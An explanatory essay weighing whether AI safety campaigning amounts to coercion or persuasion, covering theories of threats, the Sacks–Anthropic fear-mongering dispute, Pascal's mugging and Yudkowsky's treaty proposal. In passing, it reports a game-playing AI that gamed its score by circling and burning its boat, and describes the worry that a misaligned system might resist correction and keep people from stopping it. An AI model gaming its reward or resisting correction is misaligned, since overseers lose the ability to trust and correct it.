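# Coercion and persuasion in AI safety advocacy, and what changes sceptics' minds

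## Warnings, threats, pressure and persuasion

AI safety organisations exist mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. They campaign for laws, treaties and company policies that would slow or constrain the technology, and much of their case describes how badly things could go. Critics object that these groups frighten and pressure people instead of convincing them. A White House official has accused Anthropic, an AI company that issues similar warnings, of fear-mongering, and the harshest critics speak of extortion. Advocates reply that reporting a danger is not the same as causing it, and that protest, publicity and votes are the normal ways for citizens to press a demand. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use "coercion" in everyday speech for everything from armed robbery to a disapproving look.

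### Who warns, and of what

Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans or permanently takes control from them. People worry about this because several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and nobody has a reliable method for making sure that such a system pursues the aims its makers intended. A system with different aims and superior abilities might resist correction and gain the means to keep people from stopping it. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely this is. In May 2023 even the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners often also talk about proximate harms, meaning harms that people already see or expect soon,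 such as lost jobs or damage to children.

For most of its history, the AI safety movement worked from the inside. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, its members took jobs in safety research at the leading companies, in government or at think tanks. Research and policy groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley belong to this tradition. Lobbying groups such as ControlAI in London appeal directly to lawmakers. Protest groups came later and are small. PauseAI wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is more confrontational. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, some of them outside company offices.

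AI companies that warn about the technology they build are separate from the campaigners, many of whom distrust them. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative." Other people who share the worry distrust the protesters. The writer Anton Leicht has argued that a popular movement exposes reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". An accusation that is true of one of these groups may therefore not apply to the others.

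### Threats and warnings

A warning is a statement that harm will follow from something the speaker does not control, while a threat is a statement that the speaker will cause harm unless someone meets a demand. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an essay on the ethics of ultimatums, uses an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. A dancer is warning his partner if he tells her he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time, but he is threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose.

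Thomas Schelling, an economist and theorist of nuclear deterrence, distinguished threats from warnings by the speaker's incentives rather than his control over the harm. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he wrote that a person who makes a threat announces that he will do something "he would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came. Someone who promises to blow up himself and everyone else in the room unless you close the window is making a threat, because he will not want to do it even if the window stays open. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, that is a threat. So a speaker can have complete control over the harm and still be giving a warning in this sense.

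Schelling added a complication in a footnote. People who make threats often first change their own incentives, for example by staking their reputation on carrying the threat out. Once they have done that, the announcement is true and, taken by itself, is a warning, while the threatening part was the earlier change to their incentives.

### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms for most later philosophy on the subject. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, one person coerces another when he tries to stop her from doing something by credibly saying he will attach a bad consequence to it, and she refrains partly to avoid that consequence. If she does it anyway, he has only attempted coercion.

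Ordinary offers have the same form as threats. A shopkeeper, in effect, tells you that you will go without the goods unless you pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or a pharmaceutical company. A threat would leave the listener worse off than in the normal course of events, and an offer would not. But the "normal" baseline can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does him a service. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but plainly a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the listener would prefer.

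Later philosophers amended the scheme in ways that bear on political campaigns:

- Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they were used to being, yet has merely made a poorer offer. The example appears in a course handout on his work, *Coercion* (2026).
- Alan Wertheimer asked whether the speaker would make the listener worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. He also required that the threat leave her no reasonable choice but to give in, which rules out trivial threats.
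- David Zimmerman pictured a destitute man on an island whom an employer offers a pittance. If the employer has been stopping anyone from building boats, Zimmerman held, the offer is coercive, because the employer is keeping the man from something better.
- Mitchell Berman held that a threat is wrongful when it would be wrong to carry it out.
- Stephen White noticed that some threats seem wrong even when the speaker has every right to do the thing threatened, as in blackmail, or when he threatens to harm himself. His explanation is that the speaker makes the listener responsible for an outcome that should not be hers to prevent.

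### Coercion, pressure, persuasion and manipulation

Coercion is the use of force, or of a threat that leaves the listener no reasonable choice but to comply. It can be justified. A state coerces polluters when it fines them, and nearly every political philosopher accepts that a legitimate state may do this. Extortion is always wrong, because it means getting money or compliance by threatening a harm one has no right to inflict. Pressure uses lawful means, such as protest, publicity or votes, to make refusal less attractive while leaving it a reasonable option.

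Critics who call a noisy campaign coercive have a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that social stigma could do more than legal penalties to silence people. But when the word is used this widely, it also covers boycotts, bad reviews and most of democratic politics, and no longer identifies anything that AI campaigners do and their opponents do not.

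Persuasion changes people's minds with reasons and evidence they can examine and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses or misleads their judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists typical tactics, including exaggerating the advantages of a choice, making people feel guilty and inducing an emotion that makes the choice seem more fitting than it is. A fear appeal (a message that describes a danger in order to change belief or behaviour) is manipulative if it causes more fear than the speaker has grounds for, but not merely because it frightens people.

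Exaggerating a warning is therefore wrong, but in a different way from making a threat. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compared someone who falsely says that a third person is about to attack you with someone who falsely says that he will attack you himself. Both lie and cause fear, but the first deceives you about the world, while the second uses his power over you. Anderson likened this to the difference between theft by fraud and theft by robbery. If campaigners overstate the risk from AI, the right accusation is dishonesty, and critics can prove it by comparing what the campaigners say with what they know.

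A subtler case is the advocate who says nothing false but leaves things out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a speaker who sincerely believes a claim and withholds a true fact that the listener might take as evidence against it, because he thinks it would mislead her. Most advocates, in any cause, will recognise the temptation. A listener who later finds the missing fact may well feel manipulated, whatever the speaker's intentions.

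### Four questions and four examples

These distinctions reduce to four questions. The first two are whether the speaker controls the harm and whether he attaches a demand. If both answers are yes, the statement is a threat, at least in form. The other two, whether the listener would end up worse off than he is entitled to be and whether the speaker has a right to do what he threatens, help to separate extortion from pressure.

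Suppose a scientist tells a parliamentary committee that she expects an AI system to escape human control within ten years unless governments limit the training of new ones. She is giving a warning rather than a threat, because she does not control the harm and cannot enforce her advice. The warning may still be bad if her reasoning is poor, or manipulative if she privately believes only half of it.

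Suppose demonstrators sit down across the entrance to an AI company's office and say they will stay until the company stops training its next model. This is a threat because they control the harm and attach a demand. It is wrongful because staff are legally entitled to reach their desks, and a right to protest does not normally include a right to block the door. But a company can wait out a blocked doorway for an afternoon, so on Wertheimer's account the demonstrators have not coerced it. They would probably dispute this legal baseline. They might say that if the company is endangering everyone's life, it was never entitled to carry on undisturbed. This reply is coherent, but it assumes a danger that sceptics deny, so the law is a better provisional baseline than either side's moral view.

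A campaign group tells a legislator that if she votes against an AI bill, it will pay for advertisements supporting her opponent. The group controls whether the advertisements run, and it attaches a demand. But no politician is entitled to re-election, and the group has a right to spend the money if it stays within election law. This is pressure, and it can be heavy. It may also be objectionable, because White's point about blackmail is that tying a lawful act to a demand can be objectionable in itself. But anyone who calls it extortion has to say the same of every union, church or business lobby that has threatened to oppose a legislator over a vote.

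### The company that says it will build

The hardest example is an AI company that tells lawmakers it will build a system it considers dangerous unless they pass rules that bind every developer. Companies rarely say this so directly. They more often argue that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would take the lead.

The company controls its own system but not its rivals'. It attaches a demand to its warning, as someone making a threat would, but it is asking for rules that would also restrict itself. The company would lose something under those rules, unless they burdened its smaller competitors more, as its critics suspect.

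Nozick discussed a close parallel, in which an employer tells his workers that he will shut the business if they vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, separates four versions of the case. An employer who would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing only to defeat the vote, is making a threat. So is one who does not care either way and makes the announcement to deter the workers. An employer who would prefer to close, and says so only to inform them, is giving a warning. The disputed case is an employer who would prefer to close but says so to sway the vote. Nozick was inclined not to call this a threat. He compared the employer to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher hopes to change the student's behaviour, but has not chosen the failing grade for that purpose.

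By this reasoning, a company that would build the system anyway, for profit or because it thinks it can do so more safely than others, is not making a threat, even if it hopes to alarm lawmakers into acting. Outsiders cannot inspect its motives, but they can look at its conduct, such as whether it has ever slowed down when doing so cost it money. They can also ask how it acquired the incentives it now reports. A company that raises billions on the promise of a powerful system, and afterwards says truthfully that it cannot afford to stop, closely resembles Schelling's speaker, who changes his own incentives and then issues a warning. Zimmerman's island is relevant to lobbying, because a company that worked behind the scenes against binding rules would be helping to create the predicament it describes.

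A company that threatens nobody is still open to a different complaint. G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) examines the argument that low taxes on talented people help the poor, because the talented work harder when they keep more. Cohen did not dispute this, but pointed out that it is true only because the talented would choose to work less if taxes rose. When they make the argument on their own behalf, they are therefore citing their own choice as a constraint. Cohen's extreme case was a kidnapper. As Crooked Timber's *Justice for We but Not for Me* (2009) explains, paying the ransom may be prudent, but the kidnapper cannot tell the parents that justice requires them to pay. Similarly, a bystander can reasonably argue that "someone will build it, so there must be rules", but the argument is awkward when it comes from the company building it.

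Current law may permit the company to build, but the more seriously one takes its own account of the danger, the harder it is to believe that it has any moral right to expose the public to it. The company's best answer is that its restraint would not lower the total risk, because others would build the same thing just as soon. Much of the case depends on whether that factual claim about rivals is true. "Extortion" is the wrong word if it is, because the company is then describing a predicament it shares with everyone else. But if the claim is false, the company is presenting its own decision to lawmakers as inevitable.

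### Five kinds of sceptic

A campaign can avoid coercion and still fail to persuade. A sceptic is someone who doubts the risk, its urgency, the proposed remedy or the motives of those who warn of it. These doubts have different cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

Some sceptics think AI systems are nowhere near able to overpower humanity and may never be. They could be persuaded by AI performance on tasks they agreed beforehand would count as evidence. Vivid stories about superintelligence will not persuade them, because such stories start from the capability they doubt.

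People who doubt the danger accept that AI systems may become very capable but expect them to remain obedient tools, so another impressive test score gives them no reason to change their minds. They need evidence about behaviour, such as experiments or incidents in which a system worked against its instructions, and an argument connecting those episodes to a large-scale loss of control.

Doubts about urgency depend on when the danger might arrive and how long a remedy would take. Transformer reports that Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK finds hope in the British campaign against the slave trade, which took twenty years from its founding committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807. Someone who expects dangerous AI in fifty years can accept that pace, but someone who expects it in five cannot, even if they agree about everything else.

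A person can be thoroughly alarmed and still doubt the remedy. She may think that nobody could verify a pause, or that it would let a hostile government take the lead. Leicht's objection is partly of this kind, since he fears that a mass movement would push "untractable or misguided proposals". More frightening descriptions of the danger won't persuade such people, who want to know how inspection and enforcement would work.

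Other sceptics suspect the speaker of seeking money, attention or favourable regulation. They have reason to discount the speaker's testimony, but no reason to discount an argument they can check for themselves. Independent confirmation can help, as can disclosure of funding and visible sacrifices by the speaker. A stronger warning from the same speaker may make things worse, because they would expect one from somebody with something to gain.

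### Measuring a change of mind

Studies of persuasion usually report their results in one of two units. Percentage points measure a change in a share: if support for a law rises from 40 to 45 per cent, it has risen by 5 points, although a press release could truthfully call that an increase of one eighth. For answers on a scale, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which takes its name from the statistician Jacob Cohen:

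*d* = (average in the message group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate their concern about AI from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If those who saw a message average 55 and those who did not average 50, *d* is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. By Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the people who saw the message score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. A shift this small can still matter in a close election, but few of the people involved have reversed their views.

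Both units are misleading without a control group of similar people who do not get the message, ideally with everyone assigned at random. Suppose an organisation surveys viewers before a video and again a week later, and support for regulation rises from 40 to 52 per cent. If newspapers reported a serious AI accident that week, support among people who never saw the video might have risen from 40 to 49 per cent. The video would then account for 3 of the 12 points. With 500 people in each group, the sampling error on the difference between the two final figures is about 6 points either way, so those 3 points could be due to chance.

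Before-and-after studies have other problems besides news. Viewers may give the answer they think the organisers want, and people who disliked the video may skip the second survey. If a researcher studies sceptics by recruiting the people who gave the lowest ratings of concern, some of them will have answered unusually low that day, and their next answers will drift upward whether or not anyone talks to them. This effect, called regression to the mean, looks exactly like persuasion in a before-and-after study. Even a well-controlled experiment can fail to show whether sceptics changed their minds, since an average gain across the whole sample may come entirely from people who were already half convinced.

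## The White House charge of fear-mongering against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that would suit its business. Anthropic develops the Claude models and is one of the largest AI companies. Because it sells the technology it warns about, critics can more easily accuse it of self-interest than they could a charity.

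### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had just published a talk he gave in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark wrote, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". He said he was "deeply afraid" and gave reasons. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had described a program playing a boat-racing game that learned to drive its boat in circles and set it on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought current language models had the same underlying problem. Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the code that companies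 use to train their successors.

His proposed remedy was mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on employment, mental health, child safety, and AI systems whose aims diverge from their makers'. He also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and a suspicious reader could read this as a deliberate strategy.

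Sacks replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025). He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and expressed its disagreements in a "substantive, fact-forward way". That description fits the company's policy proposals better than it fits Clark's essay, which compared AI systems to creatures in the dark.

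The argument soon became partisan. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a large Democratic donor, had defended Anthropic. Sacks replied that the real issue was an agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* (2025) recounts. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), published on 21 October, listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement. It argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, but said little about fear.

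Sacks had never claimed that the risks were imaginary, and on a podcast in May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a piece hostile to the company, quotes the remark. He complained that Anthropic hyped the risks beyond the evidence and had an agenda in doing so. People can investigate whether the risks are overhyped without knowing Anthropic's motives, but the claim about an agenda needs evidence about the company.

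### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or the agencies that should restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that established firms often want regulation, because it keeps competitors out. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost. If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.3 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $7 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million.

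Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers in the American South had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they wanted a day without legal competition. A company like Anthropic could have both kinds of motive, with employees who sincerely fear the technology and investors who would profit from the rules.

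Others in AI had already made this accusation. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

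These critics had financial interests too. Ng invests in start-ups, and Meta was giving away its models at the time. 404 Media conceded that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks about self-serving fear-mongering, but thought the point would be more compelling from someone else. It argued that he and Elon Musk had found a better way to shape regulation in favour of their own investments, by working directly for the president. Dismissing every speaker with a financial interest would exclude almost everyone in this dispute.

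### Fear as marketing, and the case for "extortion"

A company might also use fear to sell its product. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to a small group of organisations and warned about its cybersecurity abilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI, called this "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a firm that has built a bomb, says it is about to drop it on your head and offers you a shelter for $100 million. A model too dangerous to release does sound worth paying for, but a company that really had built one would also restrict it and explain why. Independent tests could show whether the model is as dangerous as Anthropic says, which the restriction alone cannot.

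Altman's joke contains the best argument for calling Anthropic's conduct extortion, which is that Anthropic trains the kind of models it warns about. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), the company said in a 2026 stock market filing that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", even though Amodei acknowledged that this kind of self-improvement might need limits. Anthropic therefore controls part of the danger, earns money by increasing it, sells tools for defending against it, and asks lawmakers to act before things get worse.

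Anthropic's position looks like a threat by the first two of the four questions. But an extortionist threatens harm only if the victim refuses, whereas Anthropic has not offered to stop developing AI if Congress passes its proposals. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and under the laws he wants, his company would keep developing it, but more slowly and under inspection.

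The answers to the other two questions reflect worse on Anthropic, which may have no moral right to expose the public to such a danger. But building the same models and keeping quiet about them would be no better. Critics who take the danger seriously have a strong complaint about what Anthropic builds. To support the charge of extortion, they would need evidence that it had threatened harm if someone refused its demands, for example by telling a customer that it would release Mythos to attackers unless the customer bought protection.

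A non-profit that trains no such models fails the first question of the test because it has no control over the harm. Critics can still object to its funding. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, noted that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a journalism centre that places fellows in major newsrooms. Such ties are a reason to treat warnings from two connected groups as less independent than they look, but they don't give the non-profit the power to cause a catastrophe.

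### Which rules Anthropic backed, and what they cost it

If Sacks was right about the motive, Anthropic should have favoured rules that burdened its competitors more than itself. In 2025 he and Amodei argued about California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to the start-ups that Sacks said the company was hurting. The Decoder reported that no other major AI company had publicly supported the bill.

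This is good evidence against the claim about start-ups, but only weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed anything. Anthropic already published its own safety policy, so the law mainly obliged its large rivals to do something similar. Anthropic also opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected that proposal by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic's opposition needs no special explanation.

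The company's position on China fits the critics' theory better. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for strict export controls, and Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chinese developers release some of the strongest open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and these compete with Claude on price. Wilcox argued that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed and expensive. In July 2026 Sacks said that the company "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He feared that labelling Chinese models as products of intellectual property theft would scare American developers away from building on them. Amodei defends the company by saying that it loses significant revenue by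 refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, though he gave no figure in his statement. The security argument may be sincere and even correct, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to make it either way.

Anthropic has also suffered from government power over AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reported that the company blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship, after what it says was about 90 minutes' notice. Amodei still went on to ask for laws giving the government more authority. His proposals of 30 November 2026, which followed his September call to slow down, included safety tests that could block unsafe models, independent evaluators inside companies, and possibly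 a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reported him saying that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

These rules would slow Anthropic down and limit its freedom. They might also protect it, since a predictable procedure is easier to handle than a directive with 90 minutes' notice, and a company worth over a trillion dollars can pay for compliance staff. Sacks had made this objection in August, when he called a similar plan for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for their queues. His objection would be much weaker if the tests applied only above a high threshold, as SB 53's requirements do, and somewhat stronger if they covered small developers of open models.

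Anthropic's public statements may also differ from what its lobbyists request. The company had given a few congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state laws, and the draft leaked in September 2026. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended it as a starting point that left out some of what the company wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, still objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states. A weak national rule fits a company that wants lighter obligations than its speeches imply better than it fits one using panic to get heavy regulation.

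Amodei maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed about some decisions but not others. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, pointed to a sacrifice Amodei had not made: he was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". According to Wilcox, the IPO went ahead in November and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The warnings did not ruin Anthropic, though nobody can say what it would have been worth if it had kept quiet. They did lose it goodwill in Washington. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, Jones (2025) described Amodei meeting officials in December 2025 to mend relations.

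The record, which also includes political donations, doesn't support a single verdict on Anthropic's motives. It contradicts the charge that SB 53 was meant to harm start-ups, but the company's positions on chips and open models are consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest.

Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026 but still co-chairs the president's science council, has not softened his criticism. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). After Amodei's November proposals, he wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious" and contrasted Amodei's high-minded words with the conduct of his lobbyists. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside the company. Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little,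 including Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Pascal's mugging

Another accusation, aimed mainly at non-profits, concerns requests for money. In a Pascal's mugging, someone demands resources and justifies the demand by a tiny chance of a vast stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic voices on AI, described the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The mugger exploits a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. He can always name a bigger stake. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion. Adding one more arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of 7.6 trillion threes in which each is the exponent of the one below. A listener may grow more doubtful as the stake grows, but the stake can grow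 much faster than his doubts.

Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets five dollars. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, replaced the threat with an offer. A stranded alien asks for $20 to repair his ship and promises a "bazillion" dollars' worth of resources in return. Multiplying the promised sum by the small chance that the story is true might give $1 million, so by this calculation paying is worthwhile. Cohen answered that a planet of people who reasoned like this would hand everything to con artists, and that the sensible policy is to ask for evidence that the visitor is an alien.

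He thought people who predict an AI apocalypse were in the alien's position. They claim that AI will inevitably destroy humanity and that working on it only hastens the end, and they fund institutes that in his view have achieved nothing. He said that since both claims are speculation, one could just as well speculate that AI will bring utopia and that people should hurry.

His demand for evidence is fair, but a prediction of inevitable doom doesn't fit the puzzle, which depends on a tiny probability. Advocates often reply that they put the risk at 10 per cent or more, while a mugger relies on one in a trillion. Elliott Thornley's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), argued that this reply fails too, because the relevant number is the chance that your own action averts the disaster. Thornley supposes that God will flip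 a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley says he can fix the result if you give him your wallet. The risk of hell is 50 per cent, but that gives you no reason to pay him, because he almost certainly can't affect the coin.

Suppose a campaign for a safety law costs $10 million and raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and the law would cut extinction risk by half a percentage point. The campaign then reduces the risk by 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A donor who gives $1,000 provides a ten-thousandth of the budget, so her share of the reduction is 1 in 100 million. If extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, she saves 80 lives on average, at $12.50 each. The result is the same whether the law cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 49.5 or from 2 per cent to 1.5, because it depends on the size of the reduction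 and not on the total risk.

A chance of one in 100 million may still sound like a mugging. A commenter on Thornley's post asked whether voting is one too. The odds are similar, since Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Thornley thought an individual's chance of making a difference in AI was high enough, partly because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. On LessWrong, another forum where the post was discussed, a commenter added that many small actions can sum to a large effect, so judging each one alone is misleading.

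The donor's main difficulty is that nobody has measured the 2 points or the half point. Saving a life through the best global health charities costs very roughly $5,000, so her gift would still do as much good as one to them if the guesses overstated the campaign's effectiveness by a factor of 400. An error that large is quite possible. The law could also backfire, for instance by driving the work to less careful developers, and another commenter on Thornley's post observed that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. If the law has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by half a point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by as much, the expected number of lives saved falls from 80 to 16, and at even odds it falls to zero.

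A donor can also check whether the gift looks worthwhile counting only people alive today. If it does, the case for it depends on ordinary estimates that she can dispute. If it looks worthwhile only after counting trillions of people who might be born later, the size of the stake is making up for a negligible chance of success, and the mugging charge is fair.

None of this means a government should ignore the danger. In *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of developing technology within a decade that humanity might not survive, the risk warrants urgent investigation. A society can act on that argument even if an individual donor reasonably decides that her $1,000 would make no difference.

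### What a speaker can do about suspected motives

For "The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness" (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. Right after reading, a net 23 per cent moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, against about 7 per cent when they did not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the content and stopped connecting it with the source. A warning from a distrusted company may therefore persuade more people over time than the first reaction suggests, if it contains an argument worth remembering.

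Distrusted speakers are much more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had students read statements from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was at least as convincing as the prosecutor. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) proposed that listeners attribute a message to the speaker's interests when they would expect it from someone in his position, and are more likely to attribute it to the facts when it surprises them. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) likewise found that corrections of false beliefs about climate change worked best when they came from Republican politicians speaking against their party's line.

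Anthropic's critics see its warnings about its own product as advertising, so it doesn't get the high credibility that a company should, by this reasoning, gain from calling its product dangerous. To benefit from speaking against its interest, it would have to accept a loss that outsiders can see and that its rivals don't share, such as a long delay that an independent auditor confirms. An individual can do this more easily. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, answered Ng in 2023 by pointing out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

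Non-profits can't resign from anything, but they can disclose who funds them. Disclosure can backfire, though. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers earned more when other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A group that names its funders should therefore also publish things that a hostile reader can check, such as dated predictions about what AI systems will do and the results that would lead it to lower its estimate of the risk.

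## State enforcement and private violence

The demand that critics most often call coercive is an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Governments would enforce the ban with weapons if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Time* magazine in March 2023. After someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive three years later, Yudkowsky wrote an essay explaining why he favoured the use of force by states but opposed it by his own sympathisers.

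### A treaty with airstrikes

Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips used to train AI, cap the computing power anyone could use, including militaries, and track every advanced chip. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he said, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

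Critics shortened this to "bombing data centres". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), described a cult of AI risk whose demands ranged from a ban on development to airstrikes and nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied that he had never called for a nuclear first strike. He meant the airstrike as a last resort for governments if diplomacy failed to stop a state from breaking an otherwise successful ban. He has since accused some opponents of inventing quotations.

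The shorthand correctly mentions bombing but omits that governments would carry it out, so a reader could think that Yudkowsky wanted activists to attack data centres. The nuclear version has a little more basis. In an earlier interview, he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a computing cluster. He later withdrew the remark and apologised, saying he had been picturing a world that survived rather than proposing a policy.

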